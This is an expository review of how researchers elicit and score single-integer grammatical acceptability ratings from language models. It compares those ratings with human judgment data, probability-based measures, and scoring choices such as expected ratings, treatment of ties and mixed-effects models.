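# Zero-shot grammatical acceptability ratings from language models: what single-integer prompts measure and what they miss

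## Rating a sentence with one number: the task and its human origins

An acceptability rating is a report of how good a sentence sounds. Linguists have based much of the theory of grammar on such reports from native speakers, and in the last few years researchers have begun to collect them from language models too. They give the model a sentence and a scale, and often tell it to reply with only one whole number.

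Cuneo, Graves and colleagues (2025), in *For GPT-4 as with Humans*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether "Who did Marcus write a letter?" is an acceptable question in English. They then asked for a rating from 1, "very unnatural", to 7, "very natural", and ended the prompt with "Return only an integer rating." The prompt gave no sample ratings and did not define "acceptable", and its required format did not let GPT-4 explain its rating or express doubt.

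The question about Marcus asks for the recipient in a sentence like "Marcus wrote her a letter", and to many English speakers it sounds as if a "to" is missing from the end. We can't tell from a rating of 3 alone whether the question is ungrammatical or only clumsy. Linguists had the same problem with human speakers' judgments long before anyone asked a model for a rating.

### Acceptability and grammaticality

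A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of a grammar, and acceptable to the extent that it sounds good to a speaker. Grammatical sentences are usually acceptable too, but Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, give a well-known example that seems grammatical but not acceptable: "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt." It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt. English lets a speaker put a clause after a noun, as in "the rat the cat killed", and this sentence does so twice, one clause inside the other, but almost nobody can follow it at first hearing.

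Noam Chomsky drew the distinction with sentences like this. For Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, they are high on the scale of grammaticalness and low on the scale of acceptability: the rules assign them a meaning exactly as they do for easier sentences, and the trouble lies in the listener's limited memory. (Not everyone accepted this. Some linguists would call the rat sentence ungrammatical as well.)

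An ungrammatical sentence can also sound better than a grammatical one. Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, describe an effect in which linguists found a doubly nested sentence better when its second verb phrase was removed, roughly as if "killed" were dropped from the rat sentence. The shortened sentence has three subjects but only two verbs, which no grammar of English allows.

According to Schütze and Sprouse, people can't consciously inspect their grammar, and a speaker who rates a sentence reports a percept, something like loudness or pain, rather than grammaticality itself. Grammar affects this percept, but so do length, plausibility, word frequency and style, so the linguist has to infer how much grammar contributed. The inference is worth making because ratings distinguish possible from impossible sentences among those that nobody has ever produced. A corpus can't do that,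 since even a very large one may lack a perfectly good sentence. Interpreting a model's rating requires at least as much inference.

### Four ways to ask

Experimenters mostly collect acceptability judgments with one of four tasks, and researchers have written prompts that copy all four.

In a yes/no task, the participant sees one sentence and calls it acceptable or unacceptable. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, turned this into the prompt "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?", with Yes and No as the only permitted answers. The task is quick, but two people may draw the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable in different places, and neither boundary has to match the one between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

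A Likert rating replaces the two categories with a fixed scale, usually of five or seven points, with labels at the ends. This is the task in the prompt about Marcus. It gives some idea of how large a difference is, which a yes or no doesn't. But nobody can answer 3.5, and the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. People also use the scale differently, some keeping to the middle and some to the top. Experimenters correct for this by converting each rating into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below that person's own average:

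$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{person's mean rating}}{\text{person's standard deviation}}$$

Magnitude estimation comes from psychophysics, where researchers developed it to measure sensations such as loudness. The experimenter gives a reference sentence a fixed score, such as 100, and raters should then give 200 to a sentence that sounds twice as good. Qiu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the reference "Who said my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?" at 100 and told it to return only scores. The method probably doesn't remove the uneven steps of the Likert scale, although it was meant to. Schütze and Sprouse report that people cannot judge one sentence as, say, 1.5 times as acceptable as another, perhaps because no sentence has zero acceptability to count from. People seem to treat the task as a rating scale without a top.

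In a forced-choice task, the participant sees two sentences and picks the better one instead of rating them on a scale. In Hu and Levy's version, the model must answer 1 or 2. Of the four tasks, forced choice is the most sensitive to small differences. Schütze and Sprouse cite an estimate that 11 participants, giving one judgment each, are enough for an 80% chance of detecting nearly any of 48 contrasts from a syntax textbook, whereas magnitude estimation requires 35. However, a choice provides little information about the size of the difference, and none about whether both sentences were fine or both were terrible.

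The prompts given to models leave out parts of the human task. Experimenters often ask human participants to imagine that a friend is speaking, and to ignore plausibility and schoolbook rules. Participants also rate dozens of sentences in one sitting, frequently starting with a few that cover the whole range from good to bad, so the meaning of each rating depends partly on the others. Cuneo and colleagues sent GPT-4 each sentence in a separate prompt, where the only reference points for a rating were the two labelled ends of the scale. Qiu and colleagues came closer to the human set-up by putting six practice sentences before the test sentence.

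### Minimal pairs

Many things besides grammar affect a rating, so linguists rarely draw conclusions from one sentence. They compare a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in a single feature. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" are equally long and describe the same event. If people rate the first higher, neither length nor plausibility can explain the difference, and the obvious explanation is subject-verb agreement.

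*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition. The worse sentence must be a likely failed attempt to express the same message as the better one, and it must contain exactly one error. Real pairs only approximate this, because changing a word nearly always changes the message a little.

An integer-only prompt shows the model one sentence of a pair at a time. The researcher compares the two afterwards by subtracting one rating from the other.

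### The sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*

Much of the work on models borrows its sentence pairs from a study of people. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) wanted to know how far ordinary speakers agree with linguists. Syntacticians had mostly worked informally, relying on their own judgments and perhaps those of a few colleagues, and marking sentences that sounded bad with an asterisk. Critics worried that syntacticians' theories might influence their judgments.

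Sprouse and colleagues randomly sampled 150 sentences marked with an asterisk or a question mark from the English examples published between 2001 and 2010 in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical syntax. They matched each with a better counterpart, taking 119 of these from the original articles and building the rest from the articles' discussion. They then wrote more pairs of each type until they had eight, so that a result would not depend on one odd verb. The two sentences in a pair nearly always had matching words. Removing duplicates left 148 contrasts, which Qiu and colleagues count as 2,355 different sentences.

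Some of the contrasts are obvious, such as "It seems to him that Kim solved the problem" and the ungrammatical "He seems to that Kim solved the problem". Others are much subtler, such as "Thomas tried to stop the thief" and "Thomas tried to have stopped the thief", where the second is only marginally acceptable.

Sprouse and colleagues recruited 936 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and did not require them to have training in linguistics. They assigned 312 people to each of three tasks: magnitude estimation, a seven-point Likert scale and forced choice. Each person saw a third of the contrasts, which gave about 104 responses per sentence type in each task.

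The result is a convergence rate, the share of contrasts on which participants favoured the sentence that linguists call better. The rate depends on how strict the criterion is. In the first column below, a contrast counts if the responses favour the linguists' choice by any margin. In the second, the difference must also be statistically significant in a mixed-effects model, which allows for variation among people and among sentences.

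| Task | Leans the linguists' way | Also significant |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 99% | 85% |
| Seven-point Likert scale | 97% | 87% |
| Forced choice | 97% | 95% |

Sprouse and colleagues settled on 95% as the best single estimate, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points. They preferred forced choice because it is the most sensitive task and the closest to what syntacticians do when they compare two examples. Most of the drop in the other two rows comes from contrasts where the ratings differed in the right direction but too weakly to count, so comparing a model's Likert ratings with the 95% figure requires some care.

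Participants disagreed with the journal's published judgments on a few contrasts. One author had marked "There is likely a man to appear" as bad and "There is likely to appear a man" as good, but participants preferred the first in all three tasks. The linguist wasn't necessarily wrong, since readers without the intended intonation may have misparsed one of the sentences. Sprouse and colleagues insist that a convergence rate measures agreement and doesn't establish which side is right.

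They also analyzed sentences individually, which is closer to what a single-integer prompt does. If linguists' asterisks mark a real boundary, some cut-off on the rating scale should put the sentences with asterisks below it and those without above it. For the Likert ratings, the best cut-off left 27 of 285 sentence types (9.5%) on the wrong side. Several of these belonged to pairs that participants told apart easily, since a sentence can be clearly worse than its partner and still sound better than many sentences with no asterisk. Some of the 9.5% may also come from differences among linguists, because one may use an asterisk where another would use a question mark.

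### Tokens, probabilities and prompts

Researchers usually find out how acceptable a sentence sounds to people by asking them. With a language model, they can also measure acceptability without asking a question.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. This is the next-token probability. After "The keys to the cabinet", to take an example from Hu and Levy, a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Multiplying the next-token probabilities from the first token of a sentence to the last gives the probability of the whole sentence, its string probability:

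$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Products of probabilities become tiny, so researchers usually add the logarithms instead. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tests grammar directly by checking whether the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair has the higher probability.

Comparing paired sentences matters for models for much the same reason as it does for people, because a string's probability also depends on what the sentence is about. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", since people seldom write about more than one moon.

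A rating prompt instead puts the sentence inside a question that the model has to answer. The prompt is zero-shot if, like the one about Marcus, it gives instructions but no worked examples. Hu and Levy call the answer a metalinguistic judgment because it responds to a question about a sentence, whereas ordinary language use just produces or continues one. Researchers often can't choose between the two measures. Cuneo and colleagues, for example, relied on explicit ratings because GPT-4 is a closed model.

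Researchers disagree about what the resulting number shows. Cuneo and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues treat it as a judgment that can be compared with a person's. Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported low accuracy and unstable answers from three models in 2023, and they take such results as evidence that the models lack a stable grammar. Hu and Levy argue that the prompt also tests the separate skill of reporting on a sentence, which a model may lack even when its probabilities correctly separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences.

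## How a model produces the number and how researchers score it

The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, a decoding rule selects one, and a script extracts a number from the reply. Researchers then combine many such numbers into a score. They make choices at each step, and some of these choices can change the final accuracy by 20 percentage points without any change in the model.

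### From the prompt to a data point

At the point where its answer should begin, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The digits compete there with words and punctuation. A standard formula converts logits into probabilities, and it includes a setting called the temperature, $T$, which the researcher chooses. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to ratings from 0 to 5. For a seven-point scale it becomes

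$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{7} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of the digit $k$, and the sum leaves out every token that isn't on the scale. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the leading digit. The formula has no value at zero, so by convention temperature zero means taking the most probable token every time. At any other temperature, the decoder draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

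Cuneo and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each of GPT-4's ratings was the most probable digit. We can't tell from the rating how close in probability the second most probable digit was.

A script then has to find the number in the reply. This is trivial if the reply is "5". *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025), a study of conditional sentences, used a search pattern that accepted any number from 0 to 100 after the word "answer" or "assistant", and every reply matched. Longer replies are harder because they can contain stray digits, and *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) warns of phrases such as "Step 2" and "5 charts". Its script searches first for the label "Score:", then for a nearby keyword, and only then for the last digit in the reply.

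Researchers usually drop replies that don't fit the required format. In their forced-choice task, Qiu and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer only "sentence 1" or "sentence 2", and they excluded 709 of 59,200 replies (about 1%) that didn't. Some of the excluded replies called both sentences equally grammatical, which is a reasonable judgment about some pairs but wasn't an answer the task allowed.

Dropping replies that can't be parsed often makes little difference. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models on whether answers to reasoning problems were correct, and could parse 94.2% of them. They tried counting the rest as "correct", as "incorrect", and leaving them out. The choice changed the total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) by at most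 .061. The risk is greater when the failures are concentrated in one kind of item. If a model mostly breaks the format on the worst sentences, dropping those replies changes the average for the sentences that matter most.

### The expected rating

A researcher who can see the token probabilities doesn't have to throw away the digits that came second and third. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models to rate a whistleblower's motives from 1 to 6, with the instruction "Answer with a single number from 1 to 6 and nothing else". For Google's open model Gemma 4 12B, they generated no text at all. They read the probabilities at the position where the digit would appear and first added up those of the valid digits. On a seven-point scale, this digit mass is

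$$M(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p(k \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $p(k \mid x)$ is the total probability of all tokens that spell the digit $k$. The expected rating is the average of the scale points, each weighted by its share of the digit mass:

$$R(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{7} k \, \frac{p(k \mid x)}{M(x)}$$

The digit mass shows how likely the model was to give a rating at all, and Wu and Shi excluded any rating for which it fell below .20. On their test prompts, it was 1.00 for the instruction-trained version of Gemma and .73 to .91 for the version without that training, even with four example ratings in the prompt. They also checked that the expected rating made sense in an easy case, where the instruction-trained version gave 4.90 to "Dr Bauer is a physician" and 1.00 to "Dr Bauer is a fish".

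*Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) goes down the list of most probable tokens until it reaches one that isn't a number, and adds up each number times its probability, without dividing by the digit mass. With that formula, if a model puts 10% of its probability on words, the score drops by 10%, for example from 5.55 to 5.00. The sentence would look worse only because the model was more likely to start its reply with a word.

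Here are two sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, with invented probabilities:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Rating at temperature zero | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0 | .05 | .45 | .40 | .10 | 5 | 5.55 |
| Sentence B | .10 | .35 | .55 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.45 |

For A, the calculation is 4 × .05 + 5 × .45 + 6 × .40 + 7 × .10 = 5.55. At temperature zero the model rates both sentences 5, although most of the remaining probability is above 5 for A and below 5 for B. If A and B were a minimal pair, an integer-only prompt at temperature zero would show no difference between them, even though their expected ratings differ by 1.1 points.

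If we draw one rating for each sentence at temperature 1, A gets the higher rating 71% of the time and the lower rating 3% of the time, and the two tie 26% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 shrinks the gap between the average ratings from 1.10 to 0.80, and at zero the gap disappears. Readers therefore need to know the temperature when a paper reports ratings.

The expected rating doesn't distinguish a model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 7 from one that is certain of 4, since both get a 4. Because it is an average, it also treats every step on the scale as equal. It depends on the first token of the answer, which doesn't always match what a model writes when it can answer at length.

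### When researchers can see the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one with downloadable parameters, can read the probability of every token. With a closed model, the company decides which probabilities to return. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what the main providers offered up to March 2026. OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and none with o1 and GPT-5. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it returned the top five, but only in some configurations. Google returned the top 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic had never returned any with Claude. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, still describes a setting for up to 20 tokens, but warns that support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

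Five tokens can't cover a seven-point scale. This matters little if the model puts nearly all its probability on two or three digits, but researchers need a rule for other cases. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* gives any missing digit a probability of .00001. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probability of the valid answers among the top five without filling in missing values and, in analyses that need the full distribution, excludes cases where the sum is below .90. This cautious rule tends to remove the items on which the model spread its probability most widely, which in a grammar test may well be the borderline sentences.

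Scales with larger numbers also complicate scoring, because some models write "23" as two tokens, "2" and then "3". The probability of 23 is then the probability of "2" times the probability that "3" follows it. The probability of the number 2 should count only replies that end after "2", since otherwise it would include the probability of 20 or 23. Magnitude estimation would raise the same problem.

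Without token probabilities, researchers can approximate the expected rating by running the prompt many times at temperature 1 and averaging the answers. Single draws for sentence A have a standard deviation of .74, so the mean of 50 draws would usually fall within about .2 of the expected rating, 5.55. Wu and Shi instead took one draw per prompt from four Claude models and averaged over 200 simulated respondents. Users can't switch off reasoning in one of the four, Opus 5.5, so a model may generate reasoning before the number even when the prompt permits only a number as the reply.

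Old results can also become hard to re-examine. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, so researchers can probably no longer get the probabilities behind Cuneo and colleagues' ratings.

### Scoring a judge by its whole distribution

Most of the evidence on whether expected ratings are better than top digits comes from judge models, which are language models prompted to grade other models' texts. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer to the other. In one set-up, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, much as a model given an integer-only prompt rates each sentence of a minimal pair. The researchers then compared the two answers by their most probable scores and, separately, by their mean scores.

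The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges and several prompt formats. When the judges scored each answer separately and gave no explanation, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs, and raised that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 72.2% to 79.3%. Wang and colleagues also compared the two distributions directly, by taking the chance that a random draw for one answer beats a random draw for the other and subtracting the chance of the reverse. This measure did about as well as the mean. For sentences A and B above, it would be .71 − .03 = .68.

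Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, make the same point with two judges that both return a 4, one with nearly all its probability on 4 and the other with its probability spread across 3, 4 and 5. They, too, found that expected scores agreed with human labels better than top scores did in most runs. They then combined the full distributions of six small judges before computing any score, weighting each judge according to the text. Over ten test settings, the average rank correlation with human labels was .383, against .304 when all judges had equal weight. The advantage over the best single judge was smaller (.383 against .341) and could have been chance in those ten settings, though it held up when they added six more.

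Hsiao's results point the other way for newer models. Hsiao had GPT models argue for and against a verdict on a summary, give the verdict, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. From GPT-5.2 on, this stated confidence performed better than the expected score on the more subjective tasks, where human experts agree less with each other. Hsiao's prompt requires the reasoning that an integer-only prompt forbids, so it can't replace one. But the results suggest that token probabilities are not always the best record of a model's assessment.

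None of these judges rated the grammar of single sentences. I don't expect the gains to be the same size for that task, but the reason for them should still apply, because two distributions with the same most probable digit can differ in any domain.

### Repeated queries are not extra participants

Researchers often send a model the same prompt many times. Qiu and colleagues ran each item 50 times, and Cuneo and colleagues ran each one 10 times. Because all the runs come from the same parameters, they resemble one person answering the same question repeatedly with no memory of the earlier answers, rather than 50 or 10 participants. The responses in the human study by Sprouse and colleagues came from different people, so they contain information about how speakers vary.

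Survey statisticians have a formula for data of this kind. If each sentence has $m$ ratings, and two ratings of the same sentence have a correlation of $\rho$, the design effect is

$$DE = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative. Suppose a researcher tests one construction with 8 sentences and runs each 50 times, with a correlation of $\rho = .95$ between runs of the same sentence. The design effect is 1 + 49 × .95 = 47.55, so the 400 ratings are as informative as about 8 independent ones. A standard error that treated all 400 as independent would be almost seven times too small. More runs would hardly help, because no number of runs can make one sentence more informative than $1/\rho$ independent ratings, which is 1.05 here.

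Real correlations are often this high. Zhang and Martinez took ten ratings per item at temperature 0.7 and found correlations between .50 and .93 on the half-correct, half-incorrect set of their benchmark. Ten ratings were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the highest correlation on the benchmark's standard prompt, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the number of equivalent independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123.

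At temperature zero, the correlation between repeated runs is close to 1. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, ran each of its 225 scenarios 30 times, and the runs at temperature zero hardly varied. Counting every run would inflate the sample from 225 to 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so *GYROval* counts scenarios instead. Repeats at temperature zero show little beyond server noise, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical replies to identical requests, even with a fixed random seed. If a rating flips between 5 and 6, the two digits probably had nearly equal probabilities, but ten identical 5s for sentence A wouldn't show whether 6 was nearly as likely.

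Giving the model invented identities doesn't solve the problem. Wu and Shi described a different respondent in each prompt, with traits drawn to match a human sample. These descriptions changed the ratings so little that the results from 200 respondents were within .03 of those from 20. They therefore based the margin of error for their main test on the 70 events behind their measurements rather than on the number of respondents.

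The sentence is the safest unit of analysis for a grammar test. Researchers can average each sentence's runs before testing, or fit a mixed-effects model. The number of contrasts on which Qiu and colleagues find agreement with linguists depends a good deal on this choice. To draw conclusions about language models in general, researchers need to test more models.

### Reliable ratings can still be wrong

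Repeated runs also show how stable a rating is. Orth and colleagues gave four open models 144 conditionals, such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", and asked for ratings from 0 to 100. All the sentences are grammatical, so acceptability here means how plausible or appropriate the conditional seems in context. They ran each prompt five times at temperature 1 and computed the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items rather than between runs. For zero-shot acceptability ratings, it was .75 for Llama 3.1 8B, .92 for Llama 3.1 70B, .95 for Qwen 2.5 7B and .98 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Across all tasks and prompts, the values ranged from about .75 to .98.

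These correlations are good, but they depend partly on which sentences are tested. A list that mixes clearly acceptable sentences with clearly unacceptable ones produces a higher correlation than eight sentences of one type, even if the model's ratings are equally noisy on both.

A rating can also be highly reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what it is supposed to measure. People find a conditional more acceptable when its first half supports its second half than when the two are unrelated. Llama 8B, the least reliable of the four models, reproduced this pattern. Across its ratings of probability and acceptability, supporting conditionals scored about 30 points out of 100 higher than unrelated ones, after allowing for how probable the second half was given the first. The larger Llama 70B was far more reliable and gave much the same answers each time, but it showed a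 difference of about 1 point, so its ratings missed the effect of support, one of the two things the test was about.

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, found something similar on a larger scale. Lin combined 11 open models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters, and compared their ratings of 189 interviews with the participants' own answers to a depression questionnaire. The raters' scores for eight symptoms were internally consistent, with a median Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of such consistency) of .91. Across raters, this consistency had almost no correlation with accuracy (.02), but agreement between separate runs at temperature 1 did (.76). Disagreement between runs is therefore a reason to doubt a model's ratings, though agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

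### What each score leaves out

Raw means are the simplest way to summarise the ratings, and they keep the most information, including how high or low a model rates overall. But they assume equal steps on the scale, and they don't separate a model's response to a particular sentence from its tendency to rate all sentences high or low. A mean of 5.5 from a model that never rates below 4 therefore isn't comparable with a 5.5 from a person who uses the whole scale.

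Converting ratings to standardised scores, or z-scores, removes differences in leniency, but it also removes the level and spread of the ratings. If a person rates two good sentences 7 and two bad ones 1, and a model rates the good ones 7 and the bad ones 6, both sets of z-scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The z-scores don't show that the model gave the bad sentences nearly perfect ratings.

For correlation by item, the researcher averages the model's runs and the people's ratings for each sentence, then correlates the two lists of averages. The result measures how well the model orders the sentences overall, which depends mostly on the large differences between them. For example, people might rate the sentences of one minimal pair 6.5 and 6.0 and those of another 2.5 and 2.0, while a model rates them 6.0 and 6.5, and 2.0 and 2.5. The correlation is .97, even though the model orders both pairs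 backwards. Averaging also hides how much people disagree with one another.

An ordinal model avoids the assumption of equal steps. It supposes that each rating reflects a position on a hidden continuous scale, $\eta$, and estimates the thresholds $\tau_k$ at which one rating gives way to the next:

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = F(\tau_k - \eta)$$

Here $F$ is a fixed S-shaped curve. The drawback is that the results are no longer in rating points. Cuneo and colleagues used such a model to compare ordinary sentences with questions like the one about Marcus, where a word stands far from its usual place, and with related constructions. They estimated the difference at −8.96. Two ratings on a seven-point scale can't differ by more than 6, so this number shows the direction and strength of the effect but not how many points lower GPT-4's ratings were.

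In a second experiment, Cuneo and colleagues tested whether capital letters in a preceding sentence made a question more acceptable. They averaged the runs and used an ordinary linear model. Half the questions averaged 6 or more, which left little room for improvement, so they analysed only the 72 that scored below 6. None of the scoring methods can recover differences among sentences all rated at the top of the scale.

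Converting ratings to yes or no with a cut-off loses the most information. With a cut-off at 5, the expected ratings make sentence A acceptable and B unacceptable, while the digits reported at temperature zero make both acceptable. With a cut-off at 4, both measures accept both sentences. The result also depends heavily on the model's leniency. Lin compares a model that consistently rates too high or too low to a bathroom scale whose zero is in the wrong place. In Lin's study, typical set-ups of Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally good at ranking people by severity, but at the questionnaire's usual threshold Qwen would flag 24% of people and Mistral 80%.

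A lenient model could likewise fail a yes/no grammar test even if it ranks the sentences almost perfectly. One remedy is to set the cut-off separately for each model using sentences with known labels, then test it on other sentences. When Lin did this with 40 labelled participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. No cut-off will perfectly separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences, though, since none did for the human ratings that Sprouse and colleagues collected.

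### Ties within minimal pairs

Comparing the two sentences of a minimal pair avoids the need for a cut-off, because a model that tends to give high ratings does so for both sentences. But whole-number ratings often tie, especially at temperature zero, so researchers have to decide how to score ties. Suppose a model rates 100 pairs and gives the better sentence a higher rating in 60, a lower rating in 10 and an equal rating in 30.

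| Treatment of the 30 ties | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Give half a point each | (60 + 15) / 100 | 75% |
| Leave them out | 60 / 70 | 86% |
| Break them by expected rating, with 21 of 30 correct | (60 + 21) / 100 | 81% |

The scoring rule changes both the accuracy, which ranges from 60% to 86% for the same ratings, and the chance level. A model that answers 5 to everything scores 0% under the first rule and 50% under the second, and it has no score under the third.

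Counting ties as wrong makes sense for testing whether the ratings themselves distinguish the sentences, but less sense for testing whether the model has any preference, since a tie may hide one. Wang and colleagues, who gave half a point per tie, found that GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs and that the mean score picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. Getting 72% instead of half adds .17 × .22, or 3.7 percentage points, which is nearly all of GPT-4o's 4-point gain from using the mean. Llama 3.1 8B tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean was right in 69% of them, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points. With a 99-point scale instead of a 9-point one, GPT-4o still tied on 20% of pairs and Llama on 24%.

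Ties matter most when researchers compare ratings with string probabilities, because two different sentences almost never have exactly the same probability. Counting every tie as an error therefore lowers the accuracy of the ratings but has almost no effect on the accuracy of the probabilities.

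## The case that the ratings are judgments comparable to people's

Since linguists infer a speaker's grammar from the speaker's judgments, some researchers think the same inference should work for a language model. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, argues that if models reliably rate sentences the way people do, we may infer that they have some form of syntactic representation and describe it in the terms we use for people. Johnsen holds that the same evidence should count in both cases, but doesn't claim that models know a language as people do.

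Agreement with people's ratings is only weak evidence that a model's ratings are comparable judgments. A model that gave high ratings to short, plausible sentences made of common words would agree with people fairly often, because grammatical sentences tend to have those properties. Minimal pairs rule out much of this explanation, and interactions rule out more. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, for example when some property of a clause makes a question sound bad but not the matching statement. A bias towards common words should affect the question and the statement alike.

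Suppose a model is given the instructions and sentences from a human experiment, and its ratings show the same ordering of sentences and the same interactions as people's. The simplest explanation is that the model has learned what people's judgments reflect, even if it computes its answers differently. Qiu and colleagues ran the first large test of the ordering, and Cuneo and colleagues tested an interaction.

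### ChatGPT on the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences

In a June 2024 preprint, Qiu and colleagues tested the February 13, 2023 version of ChatGPT on the 2,355 sentences from the study by Sprouse and colleagues. They ran each item 50 times, each time in a separate session with no other test items, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. In the prompts for magnitude estimation and forced choice, they asked ChatGPT to "serve as a linguist", so it isn't obvious whether to expect a layperson's answers or an expert's.

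The correlations below are between ChatGPT's average and people's average for each sentence, or for each pair in forced choice. The other columns show on how many of the 148 contrasts the responses favoured the linguists' choice. The "simple test" is a two-tailed t-test for the rating tasks and a two-tailed sign test for forced choice.

| Task | Correlation with people | ChatGPT, any margin | ChatGPT, simple test | ChatGPT, mixed model | People, simple test | People, mixed model |
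|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | .69 | 139 | 134 | 108 | 132 | 127 |
| Likert scale | .72 | 141 | 139 | 111 | 133 | 129 |
| Forced choice | .39 | 133 | 130 | 131 | 139 | 135 |

ChatGPT's convergence rate with linguists ranges from 73% to 95%, depending on the task and the test. Qiu and colleagues' single best estimate is 89%, from the mixed model for forced choice, which they used following Sprouse and colleagues. Sprouse and colleagues put ordinary speakers at 95% by this criterion, but Qiu and colleagues got 91% when they reanalysed the same human data with newer software. On the reanalysed figures, ChatGPT agrees with linguists on four fewer contrasts than people do.

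This is impressive for a model from early 2023 that was not built to judge grammar. But in forced choice, ChatGPT significantly preferred the sentence that linguists call worse on six contrasts by the mixed model and ten by the sign test. People did so on two and three, respectively. Over 90% of the time, ChatGPT chose "The teacher spoke together after class" over "The teacher and principal spoke together after class", and "Who asked who the hell out?" over "Who the hell asked who out?", while more than 90% of people chose the opposite. Qiu and colleagues found nothing that these errors had in common.

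### Why the correlation drops within pairs

ChatGPT picked the sentence linguists judged better in 88% of its forced choices, and people did in 89%, yet the correlation between ChatGPT's choices and people's was only .39. Qiu and colleagues explain that agreement about which kinds of sentence sound better than others raises the correlation in rating tasks but not in forced choice. For example, most readers would rate "They knew and we saw that Mark would skip work", with or without "that", above both questions with "the hell".

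The statistics probably contribute too, because people agreed with linguists on most pairs by a large majority, which leaves little variation to correlate. ChatGPT's answers were also close to all-or-nothing. The mixed model estimated its log-odds of a correct choice at 21.24, or odds of more than a billion to one, against 3.12 for people. ChatGPT's estimate isn't a realistic measure of its accuracy, since it got 12% of its choices wrong. Such an estimate arises when a language model gives nearly the same answer in all 50 runs, right on most pairs and wrong on the rest.

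The same calculation shows a similar drop for newer models in a task about spelling rather than grammar. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared human and model ratings of the impressions made by tweets with varied spelling. With paired tweets, GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's at .845, but the differences within pairs correlated at only .524. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation fell from .825 to .414.

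### Why the mixed model finds fewer agreements

The Likert results depend heavily on the statistical test. By t-tests, ChatGPT agreed with linguists on 139 contrasts (two-tailed) or 140 (one-tailed), more than people did. By the mixed model, it agreed on only 111, compared with 129 for people.

For each contrast, the t-test compares 400 ratings of the better sentences with 400 of the worse ones (eight sentences of each kind, with 50 runs per sentence). With so many ratings, almost any difference is significant. But the runs of one sentence mostly repeat each other, as the earlier design-effect calculation showed. The mixed model allows for this by treating the eight sentences as a sample of all the sentences that could illustrate the construction.

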